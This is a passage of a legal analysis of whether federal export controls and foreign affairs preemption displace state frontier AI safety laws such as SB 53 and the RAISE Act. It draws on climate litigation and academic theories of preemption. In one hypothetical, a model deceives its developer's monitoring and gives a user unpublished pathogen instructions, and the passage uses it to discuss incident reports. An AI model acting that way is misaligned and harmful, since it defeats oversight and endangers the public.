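Field preemption is plausible if the field is the licensing of exports. BIS decides which items need a license and who may receive them, under detailed, frequently changing rules that officials coordinate with other governments. A state export license would add to a system that Congress gave to one department. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not license exports. They apply even to a developer that has no foreign customers and employs only Americans, and they impose nothing extra on one that exports.

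A challenger could bring the state laws inside the preempted field only by defining it as everything concerning technologies that BIS might control. That would cover semiconductors, machine tools, chemicals, lasers and much ordinary manufacturing, which states regulate for worker safety and pollution. A California chemical plant must follow state rules on leaks even when its products need an export license.

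The obstacle theory relies on the act's statements of policy. Congress declared that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology, and BIS quoted that language when it issued the weights rule. A challenger could argue that state paperwork slows American developers and so undermines their lead. But in the passage on leadership, Congress told Commerce to keep checking the effect of its own export controls, out of concern that federal officials would restrict too much. Reading the passage to bar state safety laws would add a purpose that Congress did not mention.

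### Foreign trade and the "one voice" test

The Import-Export Clause of Article I, section 10 limits state taxes on imports and exports. In *Michelin Tire v. Wages* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed a Georgia county to apply its ordinary property tax to imported tires because the tax did not single out imports. The only charges in the frontier AI statutes are the shares of program costs that New York and Illinois collect from large developers. A developer owes its share whether or not it sells abroad, so the clause should not bar these charges.

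Courts read the Foreign Commerce Clause as limiting the states even when Congress has not acted. It resembles the dormant foreign affairs doctrine but protects trade rather than diplomacy.

The main test comes from *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979). Japanese shipping companies registered their cargo containers in Japan and used them only in international trade. Los Angeles County and several cities taxed the containers in their ports on a given day each year, although Japan already taxed them at full value. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it created a risk that two countries would tax the same property and kept the federal government from speaking with "one voice" on foreign trade. Japan did not tax American containers, and the Court feared that Japan might retaliate against the United States as a whole.

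Later cases made the test easier for states to pass. In *Container Corporation v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983), an American paperboard company objected to the California tax method that Barclays challenged a decade later. The Court upheld the tax and said a state breaks the one-voice rule if its tax raises foreign policy issues that belong to the federal government or violates "a clear federal directive". The taxpayer was a domestic company, which made foreign retaliation less likely, and the Court found no federal statute or treaty that prohibited the method.

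In *Wardair Canada v. Florida Department of Revenue* (1986), a Canadian charter airline challenged Florida's tax on aviation fuel. The United States supported the airline, but it had signed more than 70 aviation agreements with other countries. The agreements barred national fuel taxes, but none barred state ones. The Court concluded that the federal government had chosen to let states tax fuel. The Foreign Commerce Clause prevents states from interfering when the federal government has not decided, and it does not require that federal policy favor foreign trade. *Barclays* (1994) went further and accepted Congress's inaction as enough to show that the federal government permitted a state tax.

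These decisions favor California and New York. Neither state taxes foreign trade or treats foreign developers worse than American ones, and no statute or treaty directs states not to regulate AI safety. Under *Barclays*, the administration's statements against state AI laws are not a substitute for one.

A foreign developer could make a better argument from the first half of *Japan Line*, which concerns double burdens. A French company might have to satisfy European safety rules and three state statutes for the same model. But these rules may not multiply the burden the way two taxes on a container's full value do, because governments may accept the same safety document. The argument would be stronger if states began to demand different tests or incompatible formats.

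*National Foreign Trade Council v. Giannoulias* (2007) illustrates the kind of state law that fails in court. Illinois had passed a law aimed at Sudan, whose government was responsible for mass killings in Darfur. One part restricted the state treasurer's deposits to banks that had certain borrowers certify that they did no business in Sudan. Another barred public pension funds in the state from investing in companies with ties to Sudan. A trade group and several local pension funds sued in the federal district court in Chicago.

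Judge Matthew Kennelly held that federal sanctions on Sudan preempted the banking provision, following *Crosby*. He did not find the pension provision preempted, but struck it down under the Foreign Commerce Clause because it burdened trade with one foreign country. He rejected Illinois's argument that it was acting as an investor, because the state was controlling how local funds invested their money.

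Congress responded within the year by passing the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act, which President George W. Bush signed on December 31, 2007. The Act allowed states to sell their investments in companies that worked in Sudan's oil, power, mining and military equipment industries. Congress can therefore allow state measures that the Foreign Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. It could also end any doubt about whether federal law preempts the state frontier AI statutes by adding a sentence to the next export control bill.

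The Illinois law penalized companies for dealing with Sudan. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not base their requirements on where a developer sells its model or who its foreign partners are. A state rule that barred the export of model weights to particular countries would be much more like the Illinois law.

### An incident report with controlled data

The most likely direct conflict between export controls and a state AI law involves a safety incident report. Suppose a frontier model deceives its developer's monitoring system and gives a user a method for producing a dangerous pathogen. The pathogen is on the federal control list, and one step in the method does not appear in any published paper. The developer classifies this as a critical safety incident, and its engineers write a report that includes the full method to show how serious the failure was.

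The incident report has to reach California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and New York's office within 72 hours. One of the analysts who read incident reports in Sacramento is a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

Emailing the report from San Francisco to Sacramento is not an export. But the unpublished step in it is controlled technology, so it is released when the analyst reads the report. The developer could be liable if it knew that he would read the file. The state office could be liable too, since the 2018 act applies to government bodies as well as companies.

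| Who handles the report in the state office | Is there a deemed export? |
|---|---|
| A U.S. citizen, permanent resident or refugee reads it | No |
| A foreign national works in the office but never opens the file | No, because potential access is not a release |
| A foreign national reads a version without the controlled step | No |
| A foreign national reads the controlled step | Yes, and it may need a license |

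A developer can easily comply with both export controls and state reporting laws by leaving the method out of its incident report. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires much the same information. A developer can report that its model evaded monitoring and gave a user unpublished instructions for producing a named pathogen, without including the instructions in the report.

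The state can also control who reads the file. It can still hire foreign nationals, as long as it keeps certain documents from certain people. Public universities already do this in their laboratories, and failing to do so can be a crime. In 2008, a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, of sharing technical data from an Air Force drone project with Chinese and Iranian graduate students. His case fell under the stricter rules for weapons, but the offense was of the same kind.

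Applying for a federal license would not solve the problem in time, because the government can take up to 90 days to decide, far longer than either state allows. The option to apply would also be a weak argument for the states in court. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), generic drug makers could not change their warning labels without help from federal regulators. The Supreme Court held that this made it impossible for them to comply with both state and federal law, even though they could have asked for that help. A court would probably find a state duty preempted if a company could meet it only with a federal license.

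A developer can meet the state duty to report an incident by leaving the export-controlled step out of its report, so an impossibility preemption claim should fail, as the avocado growers' claim did in *Florida Lime*. If a state official demanded that step and refused to limit who could see it, federal law would preempt the demand but not the duty to report the incident.

A cyberattack would usually be simpler to report. The federal export control on technology for developing intrusion software does not cover information that people exchange to respond to a cyber incident. For this exclusion to apply, the state office would have to be one of the organizations responsible for coordinating the response, and an emergency services agency could reasonably claim to be one.

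Federal rules let an American company share unclassified controlled technology with other Americans in the United States without permission, and companies routinely share it with suppliers and contractors. It is hard to see why sending a report containing such technology to an American who works for California would obstruct federal policy. A challenger could still reasonably argue that sending sensitive reports to state offices undermines the purpose of export controls, since foreign spies might find a state agency easier to penetrate than an AI company. Deeks and Eichensehr suggest that federal officials talk more with state leaders about security threats, and advice on storing incident reports would be a useful place to start.

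The Illinois audits are likely to cause more trouble under export controls than incident reports, because auditors see unredacted documents and a large auditing firm will employ foreign nationals. The developer can insist that only U.S. staff see the controlled portions of the documents, or choose an auditor that can supply such staff. If Commerce revived its theory that using a model is an export, the firm's foreign employees might need licenses even to test the model. Illinois could avoid a conflict by accepting an audit done only by U.S. staff.

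## What the climate cases show about state laws with global effects

Climate change is the subject on which courts have most often considered foreign affairs objections to state rules for domestic companies whose products affect the whole world. Oil companies and the Justice Department have raised the arguments that a challenger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would use, with mixed results. The Supreme Court heard the most important of these cases in October 2026.

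### California's carbon market

California limits greenhouse gas emissions by requiring large polluters to hold a tradable permit for each ton they emit. Since 2014 the state has linked this market with the one in Quebec, Canada, so a refinery in Los Angeles can use permits that Quebec issued. The two governments signed an agreement on how to run the joint market.

The Justice Department sued California in October 2019, arguing that the state had made a treaty or an unapproved compact with a foreign power, which Article I, section 10 forbids, and had interfered with foreign policy. In *United States v. California* (2020), Judge William Shubb of the federal district court in Sacramento rejected the treaty and compact claims in March and the foreign affairs claim in July.

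The foreign affairs claim relied on President Trump's decision to withdraw from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord, and seek a better deal. The department argued that California's separate arrangement weakened his bargaining position. Shubb found no clear conflict, because a plan to negotiate something better was not a definite policy that California was obstructing. The department appealed but dropped the case in 2021, after President Biden took office.

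SB 53 should be easier to defend than the carbon market because California has made no agreement with a foreign government about AI. In 2020, the department could also point to a specific accord and the U.S. withdrawal from it, and it has less to cite against SB 53. Still, Shubb's ruling does not bind other judges.

### New York City, Honolulu and Boulder

In 2018, New York City sued five oil companies under state nuisance and trespass law to recover the cost of protecting itself from climate change. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for the companies in *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021).

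Judge Richard Sullivan reasoned that a suit over worldwide emissions was too broad for one state's law. Disputes over pollution that crosses state lines had traditionally belonged to federal common law, the rules that federal judges make in a few areas that need a single national standard. The Clean Air Act had displaced those rules for domestic emissions by assigning their regulation to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Sullivan held that state law did not take their place. The act does not cover emissions abroad, but he declined to create a federal common law remedy for them because it could interfere with diplomacy.

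Sullivan treated foreign policy as a reason for judicial caution and did not strike down a state law under *Zschernig* or *Garamendi*. Federal judges in New York must follow his decision, and a developer challenging the RAISE Act there would surely cite it. But he relied on more than a century of cases about interstate pollution, and federal judges have developed no comparable body of law about software.

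Hawaii's highest court disagreed with him in *City and County of Honolulu v. Sunoco* (2023). Honolulu accused oil companies of concealing what they knew about climate change. The court held that federal common law could no longer preempt anything once the Clean Air Act had displaced it. It also held that the act did not preempt the claims, because Honolulu was suing over deception, not emissions. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case in January 2025.

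Colorado's highest court reached the same result in May 2025, by a vote of 5–2, in a suit by the city and county of Boulder. The court also held that the federal foreign affairs power did not preempt Boulder's claims, according to Bond Case Briefs' *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025).

Much of the disagreement between these courts comes from how they described the lawsuits. Sullivan saw an attempt to regulate emissions around the world, while the Hawaii justices saw a complaint about misleading customers. An AI developer would similarly say that California is regulating how companies build the world's most capable models. California would answer that SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law.

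### The Justice Department's suits against four states

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to stop state climate laws that burden American energy producers. On April 30, the Justice Department sued Hawaii and Michigan to prevent them from suing oil companies over climate change, before either had done so. Trump's December order on AI took the same approach as his April order.

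Hawaii filed its suit the next day anyway. A federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's case against Michigan in January 2026 without deciding whether federal law would preempt the state's claims. The federal government would have a more concrete law to challenge in SB 53, which already imposes duties on companies.

On May 1, 2025, the department also sued New York and Vermont over their "climate superfund" laws. These laws charge the largest fossil fuel producers, based on their past emissions, for part of each state's cost of adapting to climate change. New York wants to collect $75 billion over 25 years. In both cases, the department pleaded foreign affairs preemption as a separate claim, alongside claims under the Clean Air Act and the Commerce Clause. It used none of those theories when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law.

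The superfund laws are more exposed to a foreign affairs claim than the frontier AI statutes are. To calculate each company's bill, officials have to assign responsibility for emissions that occurred all over the world. State officials enforcing SB 53 don't have to do anything similar, because each company is responsible for its own documents and reports.

### The pipeline under the Great Lakes

A challenger's most useful recent precedent comes from a dispute over Enbridge's Line 5, an oil pipeline that runs from Wisconsin to Ontario and crosses the lakebed where Lake Michigan meets Lake Huron. Michigan ended the company's right to use the lakebed in November 2020, after ships' anchors or cables had struck the line in at least three incidents.

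Judge Robert Jonker of the federal district court in western Michigan held that foreign affairs preemption barred the state from enforcing that decision. He accepted that Michigan was concerned about safety, but thought that the federal Pipeline Safety Act of 1992 had removed pipeline safety from the areas of traditional state responsibility and that Michigan's action would disturb relations with Canada. The state appealed to the Sixth Circuit.

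In EarthRights International's *Brief of Amici Curiae Professors of Foreign Relations Law* (2026), five law professors urged the appeals court to reverse. They argued that a federal statute cannot show whether a state is acting within its traditional authority, because the dormant doctrine applies where there is no such statute. They also argued that a 1977 pipeline treaty with Canada lets "appropriate governmental authorities" regulate pipelines, and that courts cannot enforce the treaty without legislation.

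The professors have the better view of the 1992 act. If other courts adopted Jonker's method, a challenger could cite the export control statute to argue that AI security is no longer a state responsibility, without showing that Congress preempted anything. His ruling would still be hard to apply to the frontier laws, because Canada had invoked the treaty in defense of the pipeline, and no foreign government has a treaty with the United States that protects AI developers from state reporting rules.

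### *Suncor v. Boulder County*

The Supreme Court could settle many of these disputes in Boulder's case against Suncor and ExxonMobil. The local governments sued in 2018 for nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and civil conspiracy. They accuse the companies of misleading the public about the risks of fossil fuels and want them to help pay for damage from climate change.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* to decide whether federal law bars state claims for injuries from "interstate and international greenhouse-gas emissions". It added a question about whether it has jurisdiction, because it can usually review a state case only after a final judgment and Boulder's has not gone to trial. Neither question mentions foreign affairs. *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, notes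 that the Court may consider the foreign-affairs argument anyway and that a ruling on it could reach well beyond climate law.

The federal government supports the companies. In September 2025, it filed a brief without waiting for the Court to ask for its views. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025) called this unusual and a change from the government's earlier position. In 2023, under President Biden, the solicitor general had opposed the companies' attempt to move the case to federal court. The reversal illustrates Justice Stewart's worry in *Zschernig* that the law might shift with the State Department's views.

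### The two groups of former officials

Former secretaries of state Mike Pompeo and James Baker, with Nikki Haley and H. R. McMaster, make the fullest case for foreign affairs preemption in *Brief of Amici Curiae Senior Foreign Affairs Officials* (2026). They rely mainly on *Garamendi*, which they read to preempt any state law likely to have "something more than incidental effect in conflict with express foreign policy".

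They argue that Boulder's suit has such an effect because greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere. A Colorado jury would have to decide how much of global warming to blame on American companies rather than on China's coal plants or Brazil's deforestation. Presidents need to negotiate that responsibility with other governments, and a state verdict could weaken the American position.

To show that there is a federal policy, they trace climate diplomacy from a 1972 United Nations conference in Stockholm through the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol to President Trump's natural gas deals. But the federal position reversed repeatedly over that period. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, for example, and President George W. Bush rejected it. These presidents shared a preference for dealing with climate change through negotiation, but the United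 States also negotiates about taxes, medicines and working conditions. If a preference for negotiation were enough for preemption, states would lose much of their ordinary authority.

Former climate officials from both parties' administrations filed an opposing brief. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Former U.S. Government Officials in Support of Respondents*, Koh, Swartz and colleagues (2026) argue that "there is no doctrine of preemption by disengagement" and that the current government has no climate diplomacy for Boulder to obstruct. It has left the Paris Agreement, given notice that it will leave the underlying 1992 climate treaty, and closed the offices that ran the negotiations.

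The government told the Court that the United States had long opposed international schemes to make polluters pay for climate damage. Koh and colleagues reply that several of them helped write that position, and that it concerned payments between countries and never addressed whether a company could face an ordinary domestic lawsuit.

They also answer an argument based on the EPA's February 2026 decision to stop regulating greenhouse gases from vehicles. The agency said it lacked the legal authority, so its decision does not show that it wanted such emissions to be exempt from state tort law. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Sprietsma*, the motorboat propeller case.

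The central dispute is whether a president's policy needs the force of law to displace state law. Koh and colleagues rely on *Barclays* and *Medellín*, in which executive statements and a presidential memorandum failed to do so. Pompeo and colleagues say *Medellín* decided only that a president cannot turn a treaty obligation into domestic law on his own. Koh's group has the stronger reading, because *Garamendi* concerned a policy the president had carried out through executive agreements, and the companies have identified no agreement that Boulder's suit would breach.

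States defending AI laws could not use every argument in this brief, because the Trump administration has withdrawn from climate diplomacy but not from AI policy. They would have to rely on the narrower argument that the administration's preference for light regulation is not law.

Members of Congress were also divided. *Brief of House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and 73 Other Members* (Scalise, 2026) supported the companies, while *Brief of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, Representative Pramila Jayapal* (Whitehouse and Jayapal, 2026), joined by 88 other members, supported Boulder. Neither group can speak for Congress, which makes law by passing statutes.

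### The argument on October 5

Eight justices heard the case because Justice Samuel Alito had withdrawn a week earlier. Kannon Shanmugam, the companies' lawyer, argued that under the Constitution's structure, only federal law can govern claims about global emissions. He warned that if Boulder won, some 90,000 local governments could make energy policy by asking juries for damages.

*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several justices doubted the constitutional argument. Justice Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported it. Chief Justice John Roberts said that people can often sue at home over harm from conduct elsewhere, even when that conduct affects every state.

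Justice Brett Kavanaugh seemed most sympathetic to the companies. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reported that he cited a "wall of precedent" treating air and water pollution across state lines as a federal matter. He also suggested that Congress had relied on those cases when it wrote the Clean Air Act. That argument depends on pollution precedents and would be of little use to an AI developer.

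Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, gave an example close to the dangers that the AI laws address. If someone in California releases a computer or biological virus that causes mass damage in Colorado, he said, nobody has ever thought that only federal law can provide a remedy. The companies answer that a virus has an identifiable source, whereas emissions from every country combine before they harm anyone. That distinction would help a state in an AI case, because investigators can often trace an incident to one model and one developer.

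Much of the questioning was about jurisdiction. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson asked why the Court should not wait until the Colorado courts had finished, and Justice Clarence Thomas raised the issue with both sides. The foreign policy argument also took up little of the companies' final written submission. The *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) has about one page on international emissions and about eleven on interstate emissions.

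The Supreme Court's docket for *No. 25-170* (2025) showed no decision as of late November 2026. One is expected by mid-2027, according to the law-firm analysis on Mondaq.

### What each possible ruling would mean for state AI laws

If the justices decide they lack jurisdiction, or split 4–4, Boulder's suit will continue in Colorado and the Court will set no national precedent. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, told Drugmand that either outcome was plausible. A developer would still prefer to challenge the RAISE Act in a federal court in New York, where *City of New York* is binding.

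The Court could instead hold that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims. That ruling would have little direct effect on AI laws, but it might clarify how far a federal statute can exclude the states when the agency that enforces it has stopped regulating. The same question would arise if Congress barred state rules on AI development and the Commerce Department never issued federal standards.

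A ruling based on federal common law would be more dangerous for the states if the Court described the principle broadly. If the justices say that any harm crossing state and national borders needs a uniform federal rule, a developer would argue that the principle covers AI models because they operate everywhere at once. If they confine the ruling to air and water, as Kavanaugh's questions suggested, the developer would have to persuade a court to create federal common law for a new subject. Federal judges have been reluctant to do that since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), which ended their power to make general common law.

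A ruling on foreign affairs grounds could affect the AI laws most. If the Court accepted Pompeo and colleagues' reading of *Garamendi*, a president could cite a record of diplomacy and public statements in place of an executive agreement. Executive Order 14365 would then better support a challenge to SB 53, and the Justice Department would have a reason to sue on foreign affairs grounds. The Court could also rule for the companies on the narrower ground that juries would be dividing blame for climate change among nations, which the frontier AI statutes do not ask anyone to do.

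A victory for Boulder on the merits would help California and New York, especially if the justices expressly rejected the foreign affairs argument. They could hold that a state may protect its residents from a product with worldwide effects unless a federal law provides otherwise. They might also confine *Zschernig* to laws that involve judging foreign governments, which would weaken the Ninth Circuit's broader use of it.

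### Where the comparison fails

The oil companies' strongest arguments in *Suncor* come from the Clean Air Act and the pollution cases that preceded it, and no federal statute plays a similar role for AI. The Senate also approved the 1992 climate treaty and the Montreal Protocol, but the United States has ratified no treaty on AI safety. A court could therefore rule for the oil companies on these grounds and still uphold SB 53.

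The remedies differ too. Boulder wants compensation for damage that emissions have already caused, and Shanmugam described the possible awards as catastrophic. SB 53 does not make a developer pay for the harm its model causes, so it puts much less pressure on companies to change what they do in other countries.

California's climate disclosure laws are a better comparison for state AI laws with global effects. The two laws, passed in 2023, require large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and their financial risks from climate change. Business groups argued that federal law preempted the laws, but a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed those claims in February 2025. The groups had more success with their First Amendment claim, and in November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked the law on financial risks.

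The state's lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to *Suncor* than SB 53 is, because it brings a nuisance claim over harm that spread beyond California. But it accuses one company of one hacking spree, so a court would not have to divide responsibility among the world's polluters or judge other countries' policies. A broad ruling for the oil companies could still give OpenAI a new defense.

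## Which ground a court should choose, and how much of the law falls

A company that sues over SB 53 or the RAISE Act will probably plead every theory that might work. Kyocera's case against New Jersey's Russia law involved obstacle preemption, field preemption, the dormant foreign affairs doctrine and the Foreign Commerce Clause. Judge Kirsch ruled on obstacle preemption alone and protected only Kyocera. In the Montana TikTok case, Judge Molloy found both a conflict with a federal review and an intrusion on foreign affairs, although the conflict was enough to block the ban.

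### The narrowest ground that decides the case

Deeks and Eichensehr prefer Kirsch's approach, though they acknowledge that Molloy was following Ninth Circuit precedent. They want a judge who rules against a state to displace as little state law as possible, which they call a "presumption against preempting more than necessary". Usually the judge would choose impossibility or obstacle preemption, because both compare the state law with a particular federal enactment.

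Field preemption tends to reach further than conflict preemption because the judge has to name a field, and even "export controls" or "China policy" covers far more than one conflict. The dormant doctrine can reach further still because no federal enactment limits it. Deeks and Eichensehr doubt that courts should ever use it against a law based on the police powers. A ruling that frontier AI safety is a federal field would threaten the Illinois audits and bills in other states that no judge had examined, while a ruling that one SB 53 report interfered with one federal program would not.

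Trial judges have a reason to rule on every ground, since a second ground can save the judgment if an appeals court rejects the first. Deeks and Eichensehr reply that only an appeal can narrow a broad ruling. Montana's appeal ended before any higher court could narrow the ruling in its case.

Before choosing a theory, a judge has to decide whether the state law should give way at all. Deeks and Eichensehr suggest four questions:

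- Does the state claim to be acting within a traditional state responsibility?
- Is that claim credible, or is it a pretext for criticizing a foreign government?
- Does the law treat countries alike when the harm could come from any of them?
- Does the law draw on federal security statutes or standards?

SB 53 does well on the first three. On the last, its computing threshold matches the one in President Biden's revoked executive order, and the law lets a federal incident-reporting rule replace its own. But there is no federal safety statute for frontier models that California could have borrowed more from.

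### Constitutional avoidance and claims about rights

Deeks and Eichensehr also rely on constitutional avoidance. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that when the Court can decide a case on either constitutional or statutory grounds, it decides only the statutory question. The dormant doctrine and field preemption based on a dominant federal interest rest on the Constitution alone, while preemption based on a conflict with a statute also rests on the statute. In *Crosby*, the Supreme Court cited Brandeis when it declined to rule on any ground beyond the federal Burma act.

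The argument is weaker against field preemption based on a detailed federal statute, because a court can find that preemption by interpreting what Congress wrote. Deeks and Eichensehr respond that reading a statute to exclude the states from a traditional responsibility may raise constitutional doubts. That concern seems overstated for AI, since Congress could almost certainly bar states from regulating frontier developers.

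A better argument is that courts expect Congress to speak clearly before federal law upsets the usual balance with the states. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors charged a woman under a chemical weapons statute for spreading irritating chemicals on her rival's car and mailbox. The Supreme Court refused to read the statute that broadly because states ordinarily handle local assaults. A judge could likewise require clear language before reading an export or defense statute to displace state safety reporting requirements.

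When a challenger also claims a violation of individual rights, Deeks and Eichensehr recommend that the judge consider a statutory conflict first, then an easy rights claim, and avoid the broad structural theories. They have in mind cases such as a land law that openly discriminates against one nationality. The advice is less useful for SB 53, because the likely rights claim, that its publication duties compel speech, is hard to decide. A ruling for developers on that ground could also stop Congress from enacting the same duties, whereas Congress can override a statutory preemption ruling.

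### Why leave room for the states

The preference for narrow rulings depends on a belief that state action on security is sometimes useful. Deeks and Eichensehr cite Grand Forks, North Dakota, which stopped a Chinese company from building an agricultural plant near a military base. The federal committee that reviews foreign investment had decided it lacked jurisdiction, although the Air Force considered the project a significant threat.

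States can also make federal officials reconsider. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, the governors of New York and New Jersey refused to let the Soviet foreign minister's plane land. The State Department complained but backed down when the White House agreed with the governors.

When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office (2025) said the law "fills this gap" left by federal inaction. But Deeks and Eichensehr use gap-filling to mean state action that is aligned with federal policy, and the Trump administration does not want California to fill this gap. SB 53 is easier to defend as useful friction, because it presses federal officials to explain why voluntary testing is enough. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, makes a related case for the federal and state governments to share AI regulation, partly to preserve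 local experimentation.

Deeks and Eichensehr do not expect judges to cite these policy arguments. A judge who thinks state friction is mostly a nuisance could still choose the narrow ground for the reasons Goldsmith gives.

### Goldsmith's minimalism

Jack Goldsmith, the leading academic critic of the dormant doctrine, reached a similar rule because he distrusts judges' ability to make foreign policy. In *Statutory Foreign Affairs Preemption* (2000), he argued that courts should apply ordinary preemption rules to foreign affairs statutes, with no presumption for or against preemption, and should displace state law only on the basis of policy choices that Congress or the president made in enacted law. He called this approach minimalist and considered *Crosby* a good example of it.

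In the short essay *State Foreign Policies After the Burma Case*, Goldsmith adds that a freestanding judicial power to strike down such laws would discourage Congress and the president from taking responsibility for the problem. He also notes that elected federal officials often prefer local autonomy to international harmony, a choice that judges have no good way to make for them.

The two approaches differ when a federal enactment exists but its purpose is unclear. Deeks and Eichensehr would let a judge assess the effect on foreign policy if that led to a narrow obstacle ruling instead of a field ruling, but Goldsmith would not. Suppose a binding federal rule on protecting model weights did not mention state reports. Under Deeks and Eichensehr's approach, a challenger could offer evidence that allies had stopped sharing threat intelligence because they feared leaks from state offices. Under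 Goldsmith's, the challenger would have to tie that harm to a policy in the rule.

Goldsmith's version is more predictable, while Deeks and Eichensehr's is better at identifying harms that a rule's drafters missed. SB 53 survives either version under current law.

Critics of the courts' preemption doctrines do not necessarily favor the states. In *Congress and the Reconstruction of Foreign Affairs Federalism*, Baasch and Prakash call these doctrines unprincipled but argue that the Constitution guarantees states no authority in foreign affairs, so Congress could exclude them completely.

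### Frazier's obstruction doctrine

Kevin Frazier, who testified to Congress on AI and federalism, makes the broadest case for national control. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he would give the federal government authority over the development of frontier models and leave states to regulate how people use them. He argues that a pork producer can build different pens for California's customers, but a developer cannot afford a separate training run for each state. A state rule on training would therefore affect people everywhere, including those who cannot vote in that state.

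In a July 2026 paper, the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier turns this view into a legal test. A state law would be invalid if it closed off a national market, fragmented a subject that needs one rule, or hindered a sustained federal initiative. Each part of the test comes from older Commerce Clause cases:

- **Market access.** In *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), Washington State refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought there was already enough service. Brandeis wrote that the state was preventing competition, not protecting its roads.
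- **Uniformity.** In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down a limit of 70 cars on freight trains, when many trains had more than 125. Railroads had to break up trains and put them back together around Arizona.
- **Federal initiatives.** In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the justices rejected Iowa's limit on truck length. Frazier reads the case as protecting a general federal interest in open highways, since the Court did not cite a particular federal act.

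He concludes that the RAISE Act fails the uniformity test because a developer cannot train models to satisfy New York, California and any other state at once. This objection is strong against a state rule on what a model may contain, but the RAISE Act and SB 53 let each developer choose its own safeguards, and their requirements are so similar that one framework could satisfy both.

The precedents are also a problem. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's pork law, all nine justices declined to adopt a rule that would invalidate state laws merely because they have large effects elsewhere. The majority observed that most of the Court's decisions against evenhanded state laws involved trucks, trains and similar transport. Frazier replies that the case did not change the uniformity principle and that digital networks are the modern equivalent of highways.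 That may persuade a future court, but the transport laws in those cases caused costly delays for little safety benefit, and nobody has shown a comparable burden from publishing a safety framework.

The third part of the test is the most demanding for judges. It would let them infer a federal policy from decades of investment, although the Supreme Court has been moving away from inferred federal interests in cases such as *Virginia Uranium* and *Kansas v. Garcia*. Frazier acknowledges that much work remains, writing in a summary for the Cato Institute that a handful of cases "does not justify a recalibration of federalism jurisprudence".

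His approach could also leave no government regulating the field, a result he accepts. This happened with electricity after the Supreme Court barred states from regulating certain interstate power sales in 1927, because Congress did not give a federal agency that job until 1935. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, agrees that the federal government would ideally take the lead on frontier AI, but he would limit preemption to the subjects that new federal rules cover. He later argued the same about the House draft.

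### Laws aimed at China and laws aimed at everyone

Deeks and Eichensehr wrote mainly about state measures against China and Russia, and finished their article two months before President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws. Their advice on choosing a ground should apply even more strongly to general safety laws. They write that a state's claim to protect its residents is more persuasive, and less likely to cause diplomatic trouble, when a law applies generally.

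A general AI statute also has less federal law to conflict with than a state law on China does. Congress and the president have both acted repeatedly on China, which tempts courts to find preemption.

The claim that states support federal policy is weaker for AI laws than for state measures against China. Many of the China measures pursued aims that federal officials shared, but the administration opposes the state AI laws themselves, so courts will more often hear federal lawyers describe the harm a state is doing.

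### The weight of federal claims of harm

Deeks and Eichensehr want courts to weigh such claims as evidence. They borrow the standard from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), under which the weight of an agency's view depends on its thoroughness, consistency and reasoning. They would have courts give the views of Congress and the state the same respectful consideration.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Wyeth v. Levine*. The Food and Drug Administration had announced in 2006 that its labeling rules preempted many state lawsuits. The Court gave that conclusion no deference because the agency had reversed its longstanding position without giving states a chance to comment. The Court explained that judges should consider an agency's account of how state law affects a federal program but need not follow its opinion that the state law is preempted.

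By that standard, the Justice Department's general statement about security in the Colorado case would count for little against SB 53, while a sworn account of how hackers had used a particular state filing would count for much more. Courts tend to defer to federal officials on national security facts, so a judge would probably accept a detailed prediction of harm without proof that it had already happened. The judge would still have to decide whether that harm puts the state law in conflict with federal law.

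A court may also consider which arguments federal lawyers leave out. In the Florida land case, the United States filed a brief about discrimination that did not mention preemption, and the trial judge counted that omission against the challengers. If the Justice Department sued California without arguing foreign affairs preemption, the state could ask the court to draw the same inference.

### Who can sue, and when

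A developer could most easily establish standing, because SB 53 imposes duties on it directly, and it would not have to break the law first. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let an advocacy group challenge an Ohio ban on false campaign statements because the group planned to keep speaking and faced a credible threat of enforcement. A legal duty backed by penalties should be enough to let developers sue, though the state could argue that the law burdens them little because the California Legislature found that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily.

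Customers would have more trouble challenging SB 53. TikTok users could challenge Montana's ban because it would have taken the app away from them, but SB 53 does not take a model away from anyone.

States are generally immune from private suits in federal court, so a developer would sue the official who enforces the law, as *Ex parte Young* (1908) allows. For most of SB 53, that official is the attorney general. The whistleblower protections are harder to challenge in advance because employees can enforce them in their own lawsuits. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to let challengers block private lawsuits by suing state judges and clerks, so a developer might have to wait for an employee to sue and then raise preemption as a defense.

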